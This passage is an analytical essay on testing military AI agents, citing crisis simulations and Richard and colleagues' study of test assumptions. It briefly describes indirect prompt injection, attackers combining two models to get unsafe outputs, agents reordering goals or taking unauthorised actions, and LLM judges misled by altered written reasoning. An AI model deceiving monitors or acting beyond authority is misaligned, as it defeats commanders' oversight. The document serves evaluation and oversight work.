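The finding that answers vary between runs applies best to fielded systems, since the variation comes partly from how language models generate text and not just from the subject. The amount of variation measured in a simulation doesn't apply to them, because it differs by subject. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five runs agreed on 43% of escalation prompts, 65% of arms-control prompts and 99% of prompts about whether to pursue nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no. An agent might likewise identify an obvious tank the same way every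 time and vary mainly on hard cases, where an officer most needs help.

Engineers can reduce the variation, but probably not eliminate it. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which allows considerable randomness, and lower settings allow less. However, Richard and colleagues cite research in which models gave different answers even at settings that users expect to remove randomness. An agent increases the variation because each step depends on the one before. Two planning staffs with the same agent and the same information could get different plans, even if nobody made a mistake.

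A reviewer who sees one answer can't tell whether the model would give it again. On about 11% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear threat or strike in another. A planning tool could run the same prompt five times and show the officer where the answers differ. This would be practical for a staff that has a day to choose a plan, but not for a drone that has already found its target.

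Sensitivity to wording also applies to fielded systems in which a language model reads orders or reports, including Fury, Agent Network and Maven's language-model tools. But the simulations can't be used to predict which words will matter. Only two of the eight models in Jensen and colleagues' study answered significantly differently when the added text mentioned a tactical nuclear strike instead of a strategic one, a difference a human strategist would consider important. To find out which words matter, testers would have to rephrase the orders that soldiers really give and check whether the vehicles do the same thing.

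In cyber defence, an attacker can write some of the text that an agent reads. The agent may mistake a sentence in a file or message for an instruction, and attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection. Checking the file's format won't help, because a valid file can contain a malicious sentence. The crisis simulations test variations in wording chosen by researchers, so they don't measure this risk.

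### What official tests can establish

An armed force doesn't need to rely on simulation findings if it can test its own system. The Pentagon has promised to test Agent Network. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the tests are meant to ensure that the system performs its mission and meets US legal and ethical obligations.

Richard and colleagues doubt that current testing methods can support claims this broad. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on, and they argue that agents weaken all of them.

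| What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| A sample of cases can stand for the rest | Similar actions can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses sources while it runs |
| The set of connected tools is fixed | Units can add tools and other agents later |
| Repeated trials come from a stable process | An early difference changes every later step |
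| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory changes without a new software version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its goals |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other text that no tester has seen |
| An operator can supervise the system | The operator has more to watch, less time and a less predictable system |

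Simulation tests may produce good evidence, but the argument that the agent will behave the same way in the field is weaker. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent changes the priorities of several levels of command. It might be responding correctly to new intelligence, or it might have misread the commander's intent, and the new priorities would look the same either way.

Testing each model separately can also mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe results from a combination of two models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

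If the methods mature, testers may still be able to support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in a stated role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already do something similar when they specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. This is harder in war because an enemy will try to create conditions the testers didn't specify. For Griffin, a realistic claim might cover only isolating laptops on the Army's own network.

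Testers could also show that an agent reaches its answers by acceptable steps, because it can take an unauthorised action and still answer correctly. People can't read every record of these steps, so testers may use another language model as a judge. However, according to research that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

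Claims about limits fixed in ordinary code are easier to support because engineers can verify a rule such as "never send an armed drone outside this area" before deployment. They can't do this for "follow the commander's intent", because nobody can state that instruction precisely enough to prove that an agent complies.

Finally, testers can measure the variation between runs by repeating a task from the same starting memory and recording the normal range of behaviour. They would then investigate if the fielded agent moves outside that range. An average success rate alone can hide a few kinds of task on which the agent is very erratic.

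These claims won't stay true indefinitely, so Richard and colleagues recommend giving the evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and occasionally give it a sample of the inputs from real missions. If its answers increasingly differ from the fielded agent's, accumulated memory has probably changed how the fielded agent behaves. Testers would then need to decide whether the change is an improvement.

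The study uses only public documents, and secret programmes may already have better methods. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and didn't test any agents. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

They also didn't assess how to show that an operator can supervise an agent, which would require experiments on people. The narrower claims can therefore help to estimate $p$, the share of proposals that are bad, but not $d$, the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch. An armed force that counts a person as a safeguard needs to test the agent first and then test people using it, because nobody can judge whether officers trust an agent too much without knowing how reliable it is. It should repeat both tests when the agent changes, since reviewers who have learned to spot the old agent's mistakes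 may miss the new ones.
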